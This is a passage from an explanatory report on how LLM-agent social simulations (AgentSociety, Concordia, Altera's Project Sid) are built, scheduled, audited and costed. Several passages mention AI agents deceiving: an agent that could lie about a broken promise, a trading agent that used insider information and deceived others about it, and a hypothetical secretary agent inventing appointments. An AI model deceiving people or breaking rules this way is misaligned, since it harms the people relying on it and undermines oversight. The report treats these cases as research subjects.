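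Piao and colleagues use the formula because it saves model computation and reproduces known patterns in human movement. But it has no term for personal reasons, so a citizen who has fallen out with the café's owner is as likely to go there as anyone else at the same distance, unless an earlier step rules the café out. If thousands of citizens crowd into one shopping street, β may be a bigger cause than anything the language model wrote about them.

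### PIANO: many modules, one decision

Altera had a different problem. Its agents live in a game that does not wait for them, and an agent that stops to reflect on its life goals should still be able to respond to an attacker. *Project Sid* therefore uses an architecture in which about ten modules run at the same time and at different speeds. The name PIANO stands for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration. (The timing between agents is a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

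The modules run concurrently, but information takes a definite route from perception to action:

1. Each module reads from a shared record, the agent state, and writes its results back. The memory module stores conversations and events. Action awareness compares what the agent expected from an action with what happened, and social awareness interprets how others feel and what they are doing. Some modules call a language model, while reflexes use small, fast neural networks.
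2. A filter, which Altera calls a bottleneck, selects part of the agent state for the Cognitive Controller.
3. The Cognitive Controller makes the high-level decision. No other module does this.
4. The controller broadcasts its decision. The talking module turns it into speech, and the skill module turns it into actions in the game.

In the pickaxe example from the previous section, Abby broke her promise to Bob because separate model calls produced her words and her action. PIANO would put Bob's request into the agent state, and the filter could then pass it to the controller. If the controller decides that Abby should go exploring, the talking module gets this decision in its prompt, and Abby is more likely to tell Bob that she is busy. If it decides that she should help, the skill module gets that decision, and Bob gets his pickaxe.

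Altera considered producing speech and action in a single model call, which would also keep them consistent, but it expected this to become impractical once an agent had to control its gaze, face and limbs as well.

The broadcast makes Abby consistent, but not necessarily honest. If the controller decided to keep the pickaxe and mislead Bob, the talking module would help carry out the deception. A broken promise in Project Sid can therefore be either a lie or a failure of the talking module to follow the controller. The two look identical in the chat log, so researchers would need a record of the controller's decision to tell them apart.

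The filter also gives the designer a good deal of influence over an agent's character. Altera mentions that always letting information from the social module through can make agents highly sociable. Presumably, always letting the latest insult through could make them resentful.

### Removing the modules one at a time

Altera tested whether the modules mattered through ablations, all from 2024, in which it removed a module and compared the results.

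The test of action awareness used 25 agents, each told to explore and gather items. They started with no items and too far apart to meet. With the full architecture, they collected an average of 17 different items in 30 minutes. Some found fewer than five and the best found 30 to 40, largely because some started in rich forests while others had to get out of a cave first. Altera averaged the results over five repeated simulations and reports that agents without action awareness collected less. It shows this in a chart but gives no figure for those agents, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A benefit is plausible, because an agent that believes it has crafted a pickaxe when the attempt failed will waste time trying to mine with it.

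To test its social-awareness module, Altera first ran a conversation in a closed room. One character, Lila, was affectionate towards the agent, then annoyed, then affectionate again. Only agents with the module tracked the changes. In a larger test, 50 agents with different personalities spent more than four hours in a Minecraft world. At the end, Altera compared each agent's "true likeability", which a language model estimated from its written personality, with other agents' opinions of it. Both scores ran from 0 to 10.

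The slope in the table below is how much the perceived score rises when the true score rises by one point. The correlation shows how closely the agents' scores fit a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. "Minimum observers" is the number of other agents who must have formed an opinion of an agent before Altera counted that agent.

| Minimum observers | With social modules: agents counted | Correlation | Slope | Without: agents counted | Correlation | Slope |
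|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 39 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 15 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

With at least five observers, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.27 to 0.48 with the modules and 0.09 to 0.23 without them. The intervals do not overlap, so the modules probably made agents more sensitive to character. But even with the modules, the slope was far below 1, meaning that agents judged a very unpleasant neighbour only somewhat more harshly than a pleasant one. Adding observers made the group's opinion more regular but no less lenient.

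These intervals also probably understate the uncertainty. No sample exceeds 50 agents, which suggests that each condition comes from a single society, and a second society might have produced different results. Agents who gossip with one another do not form independent opinions, and Altera itself suggests gossip as one possible origin of the shared judgements.

The third ablation concerned professions. Altera placed 30 agents with identical personalities in a village for 20 minutes and gave them a common goal of surviving and running an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent set itself a new goal, taking into account what the others were doing. Afterwards, Altera used GPT-4o to assign a role to each set of five goals.

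Villagers with social awareness took up varied roles, such as farmer, miner, guard and engineer, and mostly kept them, while those without it tended towards the same roles and switched often. Altera measured the variety of roles by entropy, which is zero if all agents have the same role and highest if they are spread evenly across all roles. Each condition had three runs, which is enough to show that the result was not a single accident but too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

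Altera's prompt probably contributed to the result. It listed the other agents' activities and told each agent to keep its current goal unless it had none or had already achieved it, so Altera was partly asking for stable roles. If the ablated villagers got the same instruction, their unstable roles indicate that agents also needed to know about their neighbours to keep stable roles. The role labels call for some caution too. The prompt forbade agents to become builders, because agents can't build, yet the results include builders, who spent much of their time crafting fences.

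### Do stronger models still need the modules?

GPT-4o outperformed older models within the same architecture, but we don't know whether a newer model could do as well with a simpler one. No one seems to have published a repeat of these ablations with a model from 2025 or 2026, and outsiders cannot run one because they don't have PIANO's code.

The answer may differ between modules, because a module can supply information, such as what the neighbours are doing, or process information the agent already has. A stronger model should need less help with processing. If one prompt contains both the expected and the actual result of an action, a current model may well notice the difference without an action-awareness module. But even a stronger model can't adapt to neighbours it has no information about. When Altera removed social awareness, the villagers lost their profiles of one another, so the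 ablation removed both information and processing. A better test would give a new model all the same information in one plain prompt and compare it with the full architecture.

Newer software at least shows what designers have chosen to keep. According to AgentSociety 2's *Using Agents*, every agent still has separate files for its needs, emotions, intentions, plans and long-term memories. Agents can also maintain a to-do list, which the developers added to keep multi-step plans traceable and recoverable. The list would serve this record-keeping purpose even if the model could manage without it.

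The same applies to Concordia's components. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that if an agent keeps failing at negotiation, a researcher can locate the fault by replacing its planning component or adding one for social reasoning. Agents built from a single large prompt might negotiate equally well, but it would be harder to find out why one of them cheated. For research on harm, this is perhaps the best argument for modules, and it holds however capable the base model is.

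### Where motives come from

An agent's harmful behaviour may come from a motive that somebody wrote into the agent. This is most explicit in AgentSociety, which gives every citizen needs. The needs in the day printed in the paper are harmless: food, rest, safety, company and "whatever". A citizen who bullied a neighbour would have to be doing so to meet one of these needs, or because the language model wrote a hostile message while the citizen was pursuing one.

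Emotions are also part of the design. An angry citizen writes in an angrier tone, and the message can change the recipient's emotions. If anger spreads through the city, the spread itself confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but how fast it spreads, and through whom, could still be a finding.

Researchers can also intervene directly in AgentSociety. They can set a citizen's goals and personality before a run, change the citizen's mood during it, or send a message that provokes a reaction. Before claiming that rage arose spontaneously, researchers should check that none of these interventions introduced it.

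Altera states in the limitations section of *Project Sid* that its agents lack robust innate drives such as survival, curiosity and community. Their goals come from prompts. In one variation of the profession experiment, Altera told villagers to create a military society with strong defences, and roles such as "scout" and "strategist" appeared only in that village. Because the agents were following instructions, these roles don't show that they became warlike on their own.

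Altera adds that its agents cannot invent institutions such as democracy from nothing, because their base models have already learned about them from human texts. The same must be true of extortion and cartels. Agents that start a protection racket may have worked out by themselves that it would benefit them, but they did not need to invent the concept.

Concordia gives its agents no built-in motive. They do what fits their role, which Vezhnevets and colleagues call a "logic of appropriateness", rather than choosing whatever leads to the best result, a "logic of consequence". They have no utility function, a formula that assigns a value to every outcome, and do not compare possible futures before they act. They may appear to pursue goals if the prompt suggests it, and an agent playing an economist may look especially selfish. The developers caution that such agents are not necessarily safer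 than those that optimise.

The role description can therefore give an agent a motive. If the prompt describes Charlie as a ruthless campaign manager, nobody has to tell him to smear his opponent. Concordia's way of generating backstories can make the source of a motive even harder to trace. The program has a model write a life story from biographical facts and traits chosen by the experimenter, then write formative memories from different ages, which might include a humiliation at school. If the agent takes revenge on a classmate 30 steps later, its motive came from text the model invented during setup, which possibly nobody read, rather than from the experimenter or the simulated society.

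### When a harmful motive has emerged

A population can do harm without any harmful motive, as the ten fishing agents did when each took one fish too many. Claiming that a harmful motive emerged requires more evidence. The motive has to be absent at the start and develop through interaction. It should also persist under changes that ought not to matter, such as rewording the prompts.

Altera's experiment with a chef shows how difficult this is to establish. The chef had a limited supply of food to give to four hungry characters, who differed in how much they liked him. Over six repeats, he gave more to those he felt valued him most. Among people we would call this favouritism, and it would harm a hungry character whom the chef disliked. Altera had built in both the differences in affection and a module for detecting them. The decision to reward affection seems to have come from the language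 model, which was trained on many accounts of people favouring their friends. The chef's dealings with the four probably did not create a new motive.

Two further conditions would have helped settle the matter. In one, the chef would know how everyone felt but have instructions to feed the hungriest first. In the other, he would read a description of the four characters and divide the food without having met them. If he still favoured the same characters in the second condition, the interaction would have contributed little to his preference.

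Concordia allows closer inspection because it can save the component states and the action from every step. Vezhnevets and colleagues propose that a human auditor judge whether each action was reasonable given those states. They attribute an unreasonable action to the language model. If the action was reasonable, the auditor should look at the components that produced the states.

The developers apply this idea to an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which an AI agent playing a financial trader used insider information illegally and deceived others about it. An audit might show that, when the agent made its decision, it failed to retrieve its instruction not to break the law. The apparent criminal motive would then be partly a memory failure, and a researcher could test this by putting the instruction back and repeating the decision. The developers acknowledge that the audit cannot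 explain what happens inside a single model call.

Asking an agent why it acted is a weaker method. AgentSociety lets researchers interview citizens about their reasons. But Vezhnevets and colleagues compare their agents, in how they produce behaviour, to patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. When such a patient acts on information that only one hemisphere received, the other hemisphere confidently makes up a reason. An agent's explanation is likewise new text that fits its memories. Researchers can use it to decide where to look in the log, but even a sensible explanation should not count as proof of a motive.

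### AI agents and simulated people

Whether built-in motives are a defect depends on whom the agents represent. Real people get hungry, want company and worry about safety, so a simulated city without these needs would leave out much of what motivates its inhabitants. AgentSociety's ranked list of needs makes sense for simulating a city, although it is a theory about people and may be wrong about some of them. By the same standard, the missing drives in Altera's agents are a serious gap, because a villager with no robust urge to survive is a poor model of how people behave in a famine.

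In studies of AI agents, however, Maslow's needs are a drawback because they add motives that the real systems lack. An AI system that books travel or trades shares does not get hungry, so if simulated agents hoarded food, the result would reveal little about how such systems behave at work. The simulated agents' motives should come from the sources that apply in practice, mainly the user's instructions and any tendencies the base model acquired in training.

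Concordia is easier to adapt to this purpose, since the researcher can leave out the biography and supply only a task. Vezhnevets and colleagues give the example of a digital secretary instructed to help Priya with her social calendar but leave her work schedule alone. Several such secretaries could negotiate over the same meeting room. If one began inventing appointments to keep the room, the researcher would not have to consider the influence of a hunger score or childhood memories, and could concentrate on the instruction, the base model and the other secretaries' behaviour.

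Project Sid's agents are AI agents, but most have human names, personalities and village occupations, and the PIANO architecture shapes what they do. A company that deploys agents without PIANO's Cognitive Controller may see more broken promises than Altera did, or different ones. Before applying a result from Project Sid to other AI agents, a researcher would want to repeat the experiment without the personalities and with the architecture those agents use.

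## Who acts when: turns, parallel steps and real time

After several agents have decided what to do, the program has to put their actions in order. That order can determine who gets the last loaf, who hears a rumour first and whether a warning arrives in time. Depending on the system, the order comes from a rule the researcher chose, from a language model, or from how quickly a remote server replies.

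The word "asynchronous" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Agents are asynchronous if each acts at its own time, without waiting for the others. A single agent can also be asynchronous internally, as in Project Sid's PIANO architecture, where a fast reflex module keeps working while a slower module plans. A system can have either property without the other. For example, PIANO agents could take strict turns, and agents that each consist of one short prompt could act at any time. Contests over a shared resource depend mainly on the timing between agents.

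### Four agents and ten sacks of grain

Suppose Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dana, four copies of the same agent, share a store of ten sacks of grain. Each wants four sacks but will accept fewer if four are not available. Together they want 16, so at least one of them must get fewer than four.

Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dana each want four sacks from a stock of ten. In sequential execution, the agents act one after another. If they go in alphabetical order, Alice and Bob take four sacks each, Charlie takes the last two and Dana gets nothing. In simultaneous execution, all four requests arrive before anyone has taken anything, so the program needs a rule for conflicts. A proportional rule gives each agent 10 × 4/16 = 2.5 sacks. A stricter rule cancels all the requests if together they exceed the stock.

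In asynchronous execution, each agent acts as soon as the language model replies. If the reply takes two seconds for Dana, three for Bob, four for Alice and nine for Charlie, then Dana and Bob get four sacks each, Alice gets two and Charlie gets none.

| How the program handles the requests | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dana | Stock recorded afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, alphabetically | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
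| All at once, shared in proportion | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| All at once, cancelled if too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| By reply speed | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| By reply speed, with a programming error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The error in the last row is a race condition. To hand out grain, the program reads the stock, subtracts four and writes down the result. If it reads "10" for all four agents before it has written anything, it writes "6" four times. The agents now hold 16 sacks, although the store contained only ten, and the recorded stock is still six. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which lets only one part of the program use the number at a time.

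Measured depletion therefore differs between runs with identical agents. If the remaining stock doubles overnight, up to a limit of ten sacks, three of these stores stay empty permanently and two are full again in the morning. A researcher comparing the runs might call one society greedy and another sustainable, even though every agent in both asked for four sacks.

The order of turns can also produce inequality. If someone refills the store every morning and the agents always act in alphabetical order, Alice has 120 sacks after 30 days and Dana has none. If the program shuffles the order daily, each agent gets 2.5 sacks a day on average, the same as under proportional sharing.

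With real language-model agents, the order in which they act also affects what they know when they decide. On his turn, Charlie may see that two sacks remain and that Dana has had nothing, and take only one. He could just as well panic at seeing the store run low and take everything. In a simultaneous step, he can't know how many sacks will be left or whether Dana will get any.

### Concordia's three engines

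In Concordia, the researcher decides who acts when by choosing an engine. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend the simultaneous engine for markets in which traders submit orders together, and the sequential engine for dialogue. They suggest the asynchronous engine for social media, where users post whenever they want. Their 2025 paper describes all three as supported, but Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) lists only the sequential and simultaneous engines for version 2.0.0. The asynchronous engine first appears in version 2.4.0, eight months later, so older Concordia experiments may not have used it.

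The sequential engine can follow a predetermined order or let the Game Master choose who acts next. The Game Master can do this by asking a language model for an agent's name. A name that matched no agent could cause an error, so DeepMind added a check in version 2.4.0. A valid but biased choice is a bigger problem for research. A model trained on many stories might keep giving the turn to the angriest agent, and a study of who dominates a town meeting would then partly measure this bias. A fixed order, which version 2.1.0 added for conversations, avoids this problem but may give the first speaker a lasting advantage.

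In the simultaneous engine, it should not matter whose reply arrives first, because all the actions belong to the same step. The Game Master still has to resolve them. With a coded sharing rule, each of our four agents gets 2.5 sacks. If the Game Master instead narrates what happens when all four try to take the same grain, it might favour whoever comes first in its prompt. Shuffling the names would show whether it does.

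Bugs have also affected these engines. Version 2.3.0, from February 2026, fixed one that treated identical actions in different rounds as duplicates and could lead the Game Master to resolve an event using outdated information. Experiments on overuse are especially vulnerable to this bug, since an agent that takes four sacks on Monday may well submit the same sentence on Tuesday. Version 2.4.0 fixed unspecified concurrency bugs in the simultaneous engine. Published Concordia results should therefore state the version as well as the engine.

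The asynchronous engine runs agents in threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, and relies on the Game Master to keep them from corrupting shared data. DeepMind removed the engine's lock on the Game Master's log, explaining that the Game Master was always meant to be responsible for this protection. The social-media forum that comes with the engine is safe to use with several threads, but a researcher who writes a new grain store has to add a lock, or the store may behave like the one in the last row of the table. Older components had similar problems. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025) records that the developers made the inventory component safe for threads only in September 2024, shortly after adding a lock to stop the program from reading an agent's memory halfway through a change.

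Even with threads, a central Game Master can cause delays. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (2025), by the AgentSociety developers Zhang, Yan and colleagues, calls Concordia's Game Master a bottleneck that severely limits large simulations. The paper cites the 2023 version and gives no measurement. The objection is plausible where a language model resolves every action, but much weaker where code does most of the resolving. A single resolver can also put all events into one definite sequence, an advantage the paper does not mention.

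### AgentSociety: independent agents, common rounds

AgentSociety treats each citizen as an independent unit that influences the others through messages, with no central narrator and no set order of turns. Piao and colleagues contrast this design with systems in which one agent's output triggers the next agent's work. Such a chain suits a software team, where the tester needs the programmer's code first. AgentSociety doesn't use one because people in a city mostly act on their own memories, thoughts and circumstances, without waiting for a particular person to finish.

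AgentSociety divides its citizens evenly into agent groups and runs each group as one process, a program with its own memory and network connections. The citizens in a group share that process's connections to the language model, the city, the messaging system and the database. Running every citizen as a separate process would fail at large scale because a server has at most 65,535 ports, the numbered endpoints that network connections use. Ray, an open-source library for distributed computing, runs the groups in parallel and can spread them over several machines. Within a group, the program sends one citizen's model call and continues with the next citizen while it waits for the reply.

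Piao and colleagues acknowledge that, with fixed groups, the slowest group limits the speed of the whole system. This suggests that the faster groups have to wait, and Zhang and colleagues give a reason why. At first, the simulated time between two decisions varied with the speed of the model's replies. If a citizen's request went to a busy server, the bus might have travelled much further than usual by the citizen's next decision. The developers solved this by tying each round of decisions to a fixed stretch of city time, by default 300 steps of one second.

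Neither paper states outright that citizens who have finished a round wait for everyone else, but they probably do, since a slow group could hardly hold back the others if they were free to start the next round. If so, AgentSociety's citizens are asynchronous within a round and synchronised between rounds. If they competed for our ten sacks in the same five minutes, reply speed could determine who got them. But a fast connection would not give a citizen more rounds in a day, because everyone has 288.

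Zhang and colleagues chose 300 seconds per round as a compromise between authentic behaviour and efficiency. A study of how quickly a rumour spreads should vary this number, because outrage that appears to take an hour to develop may instead depend on the agents having 12 rounds, however long each round is.

### How much traffic the city and its messages can carry

Piao and colleagues tested the city on its own, with simulated travellers who had departure times but made no model calls. The average time to compute a step rose only slightly from 1,000 travellers to 10,000, and then more steeply:

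| Simulated individuals | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0086 |
| 10,000 | 0.0091 |
| 100,000 | 0.0180 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1680 |

The 300 steps of a round take less than three seconds for 10,000 individuals and about 50 seconds for a million. If each step represents one second, as Zhang and colleagues specify, a city of a million runs about six times faster than real time. Waiting for the language model usually takes much longer, so traffic is not what limits the simulator's speed.

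Messages travel through a separate system, for which Piao and colleagues chose MQTT, a protocol designed for large numbers of connected devices such as household sensors. Each agent has an address at which it receives messages from others. To compare MQTT with alternatives, the team simulated 100,000 agents that each sent 100-byte messages to ten randomly selected recipients. They set the minimum at 20,000 messages per second, the rate 100,000 agents would produce if each sent one message every five seconds.

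| Messaging system | Messages per second |
|---|---|
| Redis | 81,200 |
| MQTT | 44,700 |
| RabbitMQ | 23,700 |
| Kafka | No result: setup exceeded five minutes |

Redis was almost twice as fast as MQTT, but the team preferred MQTT because its server included monitoring tools. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that uses Redis.

Either system has far more capacity than AgentSociety's ordinary citizens need. Piao and colleagues count roughly 500 interactions per citizen per day. Some 466 of these only look up information about the city, such as a position, and about nine are messages. At that rate, 10,000 citizens would send about 91,000 messages in a simulated day, which MQTT could deliver in roughly two seconds.

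The test with the most agents involved even less conversation. Zhang and colleagues ran 30,000 agents, who together used the messaging system only 71 to 83 times per round, or once for every 360 to 420 agents. The test is good evidence that the software can run 30,000 agents side by side, but weak evidence that it can run that many while they constantly influence one another. Harms such as panics and online mobs require that constant influence.

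### Project Sid: a world that does not wait

A Minecraft server keeps running while agents decide what to do. If an agent's model takes five seconds to reply, a cow the agent is trying to catch can move away in that time. Altera therefore measured its experiments in real time, allowing 20 minutes for each run on taxation, for example, and 9,000 seconds (two and a half hours) for the spread of religion.

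Real-time play lets human players join without waiting for a turn and lets agents interrupt a conversation. However, it also makes an agent's performance depend on how fast it replies. An agent that thinks twice as fast can attempt more in half an hour, even if its decisions are no better. *Project Sid* faces this problem when it compares its agents with Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent, because Voyager's developers measured progress by the number of prompts and Altera measured it by time. The problem also affects Altera's comparison of base models, since a model that gathers more items may make better decisions, reply faster or both.

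Slow replies can also look like misconduct. In the tax experiment, an agent mining 150 blocks from the community chest could not reach it within the 20-second window even at a sprint, and a much closer agent might arrive too late if its model replied slowly. Deliberate tax evasion would leave the same shortfall in the chest. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to record when each agent received the signal, what it decided and when it reached the chest.

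Because Project Sid runs in real time, agents became sporadically unresponsive when Altera's largest simulations, with more than 1,000 agents, exceeded the Minecraft server's computing capacity. Altera does not say at what number of agents this began. For its study of culture and religion, it instead analysed a single simulation of 500 agents, so the variation in those results between runs is unknown.

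Unresponsive agents distort results more than an ordinary delay does. If Bob asks a neighbour for food and gets no answer, his social-awareness module may record the silence as dislike. He might then treat the neighbour coldly and tell others why. A measure of social exclusion would rise because the server was overloaded. AgentSociety should be less vulnerable to this, since a busy server makes a round take longer without changing how much simulated time it covers. Altera could not slow the simulation in this way while its agents played in real time.

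### What a seed can reproduce

Scientists usually want to be able to repeat a simulation exactly. In a traditional agent-based model, they can do this with a seed, a number that starts the program's random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" numbers, so two runs with the same seed are identical if the rest of the code is deterministic.

Concordia's developers added a random seed to all simulations in October 2024, before they redesigned the library. A seed can reproduce the local program's random choices, such as the order of turns. In AgentSociety, it could also reproduce the random choice that sends a citizen to the café instead of the park, if everything leading up to that choice was the same.

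Seeding the random number generator usually cannot reproduce what the language model writes. For example, to produce more varied answers to a question, one Concordia function gets ten possible answers from the model and selects one at random. With the same seed, it will select, say, the seventh answer in every run, but the ten answers may differ between runs.

Researchers can sometimes reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. In August 2025, DeepMind fixed Concordia's temperature at 1.0 for OpenAI's models because GPT-5 accepted no other value, and version 2.2.0 raised the library's general default from 0.5 to 1.0. Even at temperature zero, a model on a shared server can give slightly different replies to the same request, because the server may process it alongside different requests each time and round its calculations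 differently.

The model may also change. Piao and colleagues ran their performance tests through DeepSeek's public service and relied on the company's website to identify the model as DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues installed an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on their own servers. Researchers who keep the model files can at least be sure of using the same model later.

Asynchronous agents add another source of variation, because the order of replies can change. Suppose Charlie sends Dana a rumour and Alice sends her a correction a moment later. If the program requests Dana's decision before the correction arrives, she forwards the rumour. In the next run, the correction may arrive before the request, and Dana may not forward the rumour. A fast messaging system shortens the gap between the two messages but does not guarantee which one Dana's agent processes first.

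In the first run, Dana's agent acted on a stale, or out-of-date, observation. Real people often do this, so it is not necessarily a defect. If the correction comes late because Alice had to check her facts, the delay is part of the society under study, but if it comes late because a data centre was busy, the result is an artefact.

These delays can depend on technical settings that represent nothing in the simulated city, such as the number of groups the agents are divided into, and those settings can therefore affect who acts last. In two of Zhang and colleagues' tests with 3,000 agents, about one in seven requests to the language model failed, although none had failed when they divided the same number of agents into fewer groups. The software retries failed requests, so some agents probably acted later than they otherwise would have.

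Repeating a run many times shows how much such accidents matter, but it does not remove a systematic bias. For example, agents with long memories tend to have longer prompts, which take the model more time to process. The best-informed agents might then lose most races for grain. This pattern would appear in every repetition, and a researcher could mistake it for a social one.

A better check is to save a Concordia simulation just before a critical step and continue it several times under different orders. Four agents can act in only 24 orders, so a researcher can test them all. Another is to use the library's puppets, which are agents that give fixed responses. If four puppets always ask for four sacks and the outcome still changes from run to run, the difference must come from the engine or the Game Master. None of the three teams appears to have published a comparison of this kind, so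 we don't know how much order affected their results.

The AgentSociety documentation lists replay as a feature of version 2. Replaying a recorded run lets researchers inspect exactly what happened and in what order, but it can't show what would have happened if Alice's correction had arrived first.

A simulation may also be able to avoid much of the waiting while keeping a definite order. If two agents are at opposite ends of a town and can't affect each other for the next ten minutes, the program can safely let one run ahead. AI Metropolis, a scheduler for language-agent simulations, uses this kind of out-of-order execution. The approach seems best suited to worlds where distance limits contact. On a social network, anyone might message anyone at any moment, so the program can rarely be certain that two users are independent.

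### Does turn-taking make agents less autonomous?

*Project Sid* lists turn-based execution among the common constraints that keep agents from being completely autonomous. Vezhnevets and colleagues don't consider Concordia's limit of one action per step very restrictive, because the time between steps is "entirely arbitrary".

They are right that, with short enough steps, a turn-based simulation can represent almost anything that happens in real time, including an interruption. But shorter steps require more decisions. At one decision per second, each agent would make 86,400 a day, compared with 288 under AgentSociety's default. In practice, researchers choose longer steps, and an agent cannot react to anything that happens within one. In a simulation with monthly steps, Dana can't withdraw her savings on the afternoon she hears that the bank is in trouble.

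Altera's point therefore applies to harms in which timing is part of the behaviour. In a bank run, customers try to be first, and in a panic they act before checking the facts. An agent can't rush if it has to wait for its turn. It also can't hesitate if it has to respond whenever the engine prompts it, unless the researcher has provided waiting as an action. For slower harms, such as the gradual exhaustion of a fishery, taking turns probably doesn't restrict the agents in ways that matter much.

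However, agents do not control their timing in real-time execution either. In Project Sid, an agent may decide to rush to the chest and still arrive last because its model call took longer. With fixed turns, a researcher can see which agent has the advantage of acting first and can rotate the order. An advantage from faster model replies is harder to notice and may change with the time of day.

A third arrangement, common in other fields that use simulation, would let each agent choose what to do and how long to think first. Code would then work out when the action takes effect in simulated time. Dana could run to the bank immediately while Charlie spends an hour reading the news, and Dana would arrive first even if the model took longer to write her reply. The program would have to process events in order of simulated time, and somebody would have to decide how long running and reading take.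 Concordia's researchers could build this with a coded clock. Because agents would choose whether to be hasty or cautious, a bank run that began with hasty customers would be easier to attribute to them.

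## What each agent costs to run

Shorter steps require more decisions, and most decisions cost money because they involve at least one model call. The average price of a call, *c*, is

c = t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out

Here t_in is the number of tokens in the request, t_out is the number in the reply, and p_in and p_out are the provider's prices per token. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens.

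The number of language-model calls has to be calculated differently for each system. In AgentSociety, it grows with the number of rounds. In Concordia, the Game Master makes its own calls in addition to the agents' calls. In Project Sid, the number depends on how long the agents run.

### AgentSociety: citizens and rounds

A simulation in AgentSociety costs

C = N × R × k × c

where N is the number of citizens, R is the number of rounds, and k is the average number of calls a citizen makes per round.

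In one test, Piao and colleagues ran 10,000 citizens in 32 agent groups and counted 54,075 model calls, which averaged 430 input tokens and 76 output tokens each. The total was about 23.3 million input tokens and 4.1 million output tokens, or about 5.4 calls and 2,740 tokens per citizen.

The paper doesn't make clear whether these calls cover one round or all five rounds of the test, though it reports the time per round. All the call counts in its results are multiples of 0.2, as averages of five whole numbers would be, which suggests that 54,075 is the average for one round. But Zhang and colleagues counted about 9,900 calls per round for 10,000 agents, or roughly one each, which is close to the 1.1 per citizen we get if the 54,075 calls cover all five rounds. However, the two tests may have used different agents, and Piao and colleagues deliberately chose a busy part of the simulated day.

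Providers often change their prices, so the costs below use two invented price lists. The cheap model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and the expensive model costs $5 and $25. The cost with any other model is 23.3 times its price per million input tokens plus 4.1 times its price per million output tokens.

| 10,000 citizens | If the calls cover one round | If they cover five rounds |
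|---|---|---|
| Calls per citizen per round | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| One round, cheap model | $3.97 | $0.79 |
| One round, expensive model | $219 | $44 |
| One day of 288 rounds, cheap model | $1,145 | $229 |
| One day of 288 rounds, expensive model | $63,200 | $12,600 |

The figures for a whole day are probably too high, because they are calculated as if citizens were as busy at night as they were during the test. Still, the choice of model affects the cost much more than the uncertainty about rounds does, since at these prices the expensive model costs 55 times as much as the cheap one.

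Replies make up only 15% of the tokens but 47% of the cost with the expensive model. Because providers generally charge for reasoning as output too, models that reason at length before answering can be very expensive. If the expensive model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each 76-token reply, the average call would cost about seven times as much.

AgentSociety keeps costs down partly by using short prompts. A request is 430 tokens, or roughly 300 English words, and has to include the citizen's situation and the instructions for the reply. Adding 1,000 tokens of memories to every request would more than triple the input.

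Researchers may also have to pay for calls that no citizen makes. For example, a supervisor that uses a language model to judge every message would add about nine calls per citizen per day, the number of messages a citizen sends. Invalid replies also add to the cost, because AgentSociety repeats a failed request up to three times by default and providers normally charge even for replies the program can't read.

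### How long a round takes

Piao and colleagues varied the number of agent groups and measured how long each round took:

| Citizens | Groups | Model calls | Input / output tokens per call | Seconds per round | Seconds per model call | Milliseconds per environment call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 4,803 | 430 / 79 | 82 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 3,121 | 399 / 77 | 41 | 2.9 | 14 |
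| 1,000 | 32 | 4,790 | 413 / 76 | 43 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 54,135 | 430 / 76 | 5,681 | 52.5 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 54,002 | 430 / 76 | 1,422 | 3.5 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 54,075 | 430 / 76 | 459 | 8.1 | 31 |

With 10,000 citizens, going from 8 groups to 32 made a round about 12 times faster, but it saved no money because the number of calls and tokens hardly changed. The fastest of these runs took 459 seconds per round. If a round represents 300 seconds, as Zhang and colleagues describe, a simulated day would take almost 37 hours.

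Piao and colleagues conclude that model calls remain the main bottleneck, which fits the fact that environment calls take little time. The run with 16 groups fits less well, because its model calls were the fastest of the three runs with 10,000 citizens, yet its rounds took three times as long as those with 32 groups.

We can estimate how many calls were in progress at once by multiplying the number of calls by the average time per call and dividing by the length of the round. By this estimate, the run with 16 groups had about a seventh as many calls in progress as the run with 32. With 16 groups, the program was probably sending requests too slowly to make full use of the model service. With 32 groups it sent them faster, and the model's speed limited the run.

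The run with 8 groups is harder to interpret because its calls took 52.5 seconds on average. DeepSeek's public service may have been busy, although the team tested between 5 and 7 in the morning to avoid this. The program's overloaded processes may instead have been slow to register the replies. The twelvefold improvement is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of adding groups. With 1,000 citizens, doubling the groups from 16 to 32 did not change the speed.

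### Concordia: paying for the Game Master

A Concordia agent can make several calls before it acts, because any of its components may consult the model. The Game Master then needs further calls to resolve the action and tell others about it. If each agent acts once per round, the cost is

C = R × N × [a × c_A + (g + o × w) × c_G]

R and N are again the numbers of rounds and agents. An agent makes *a* calls to decide on an action, and the Game Master makes *g* calls to resolve it, plus *o* calls for each of the *w* observers it considers separately. An agent's call costs c_A on average, and a Game Master's call costs c_G. These prices can differ because the Game Master can run on another model, as the builder from United Nations University shows.

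If the Game Master considers every other agent separately, *w* equals N − 1. The number of calls per round is then

N × (a + g) + o × N × (N − 1)

The last term grows with the square of the population. The following example uses assumed numbers, not measurements. An agent makes four calls, one for each of Concordia's three questions and one for the action. The Game Master uses three calls to resolve the action and, in the narrated case, one call per observer.

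| Agents | Calls per round if code informs the observers | Calls per round with one call per observer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 55 |
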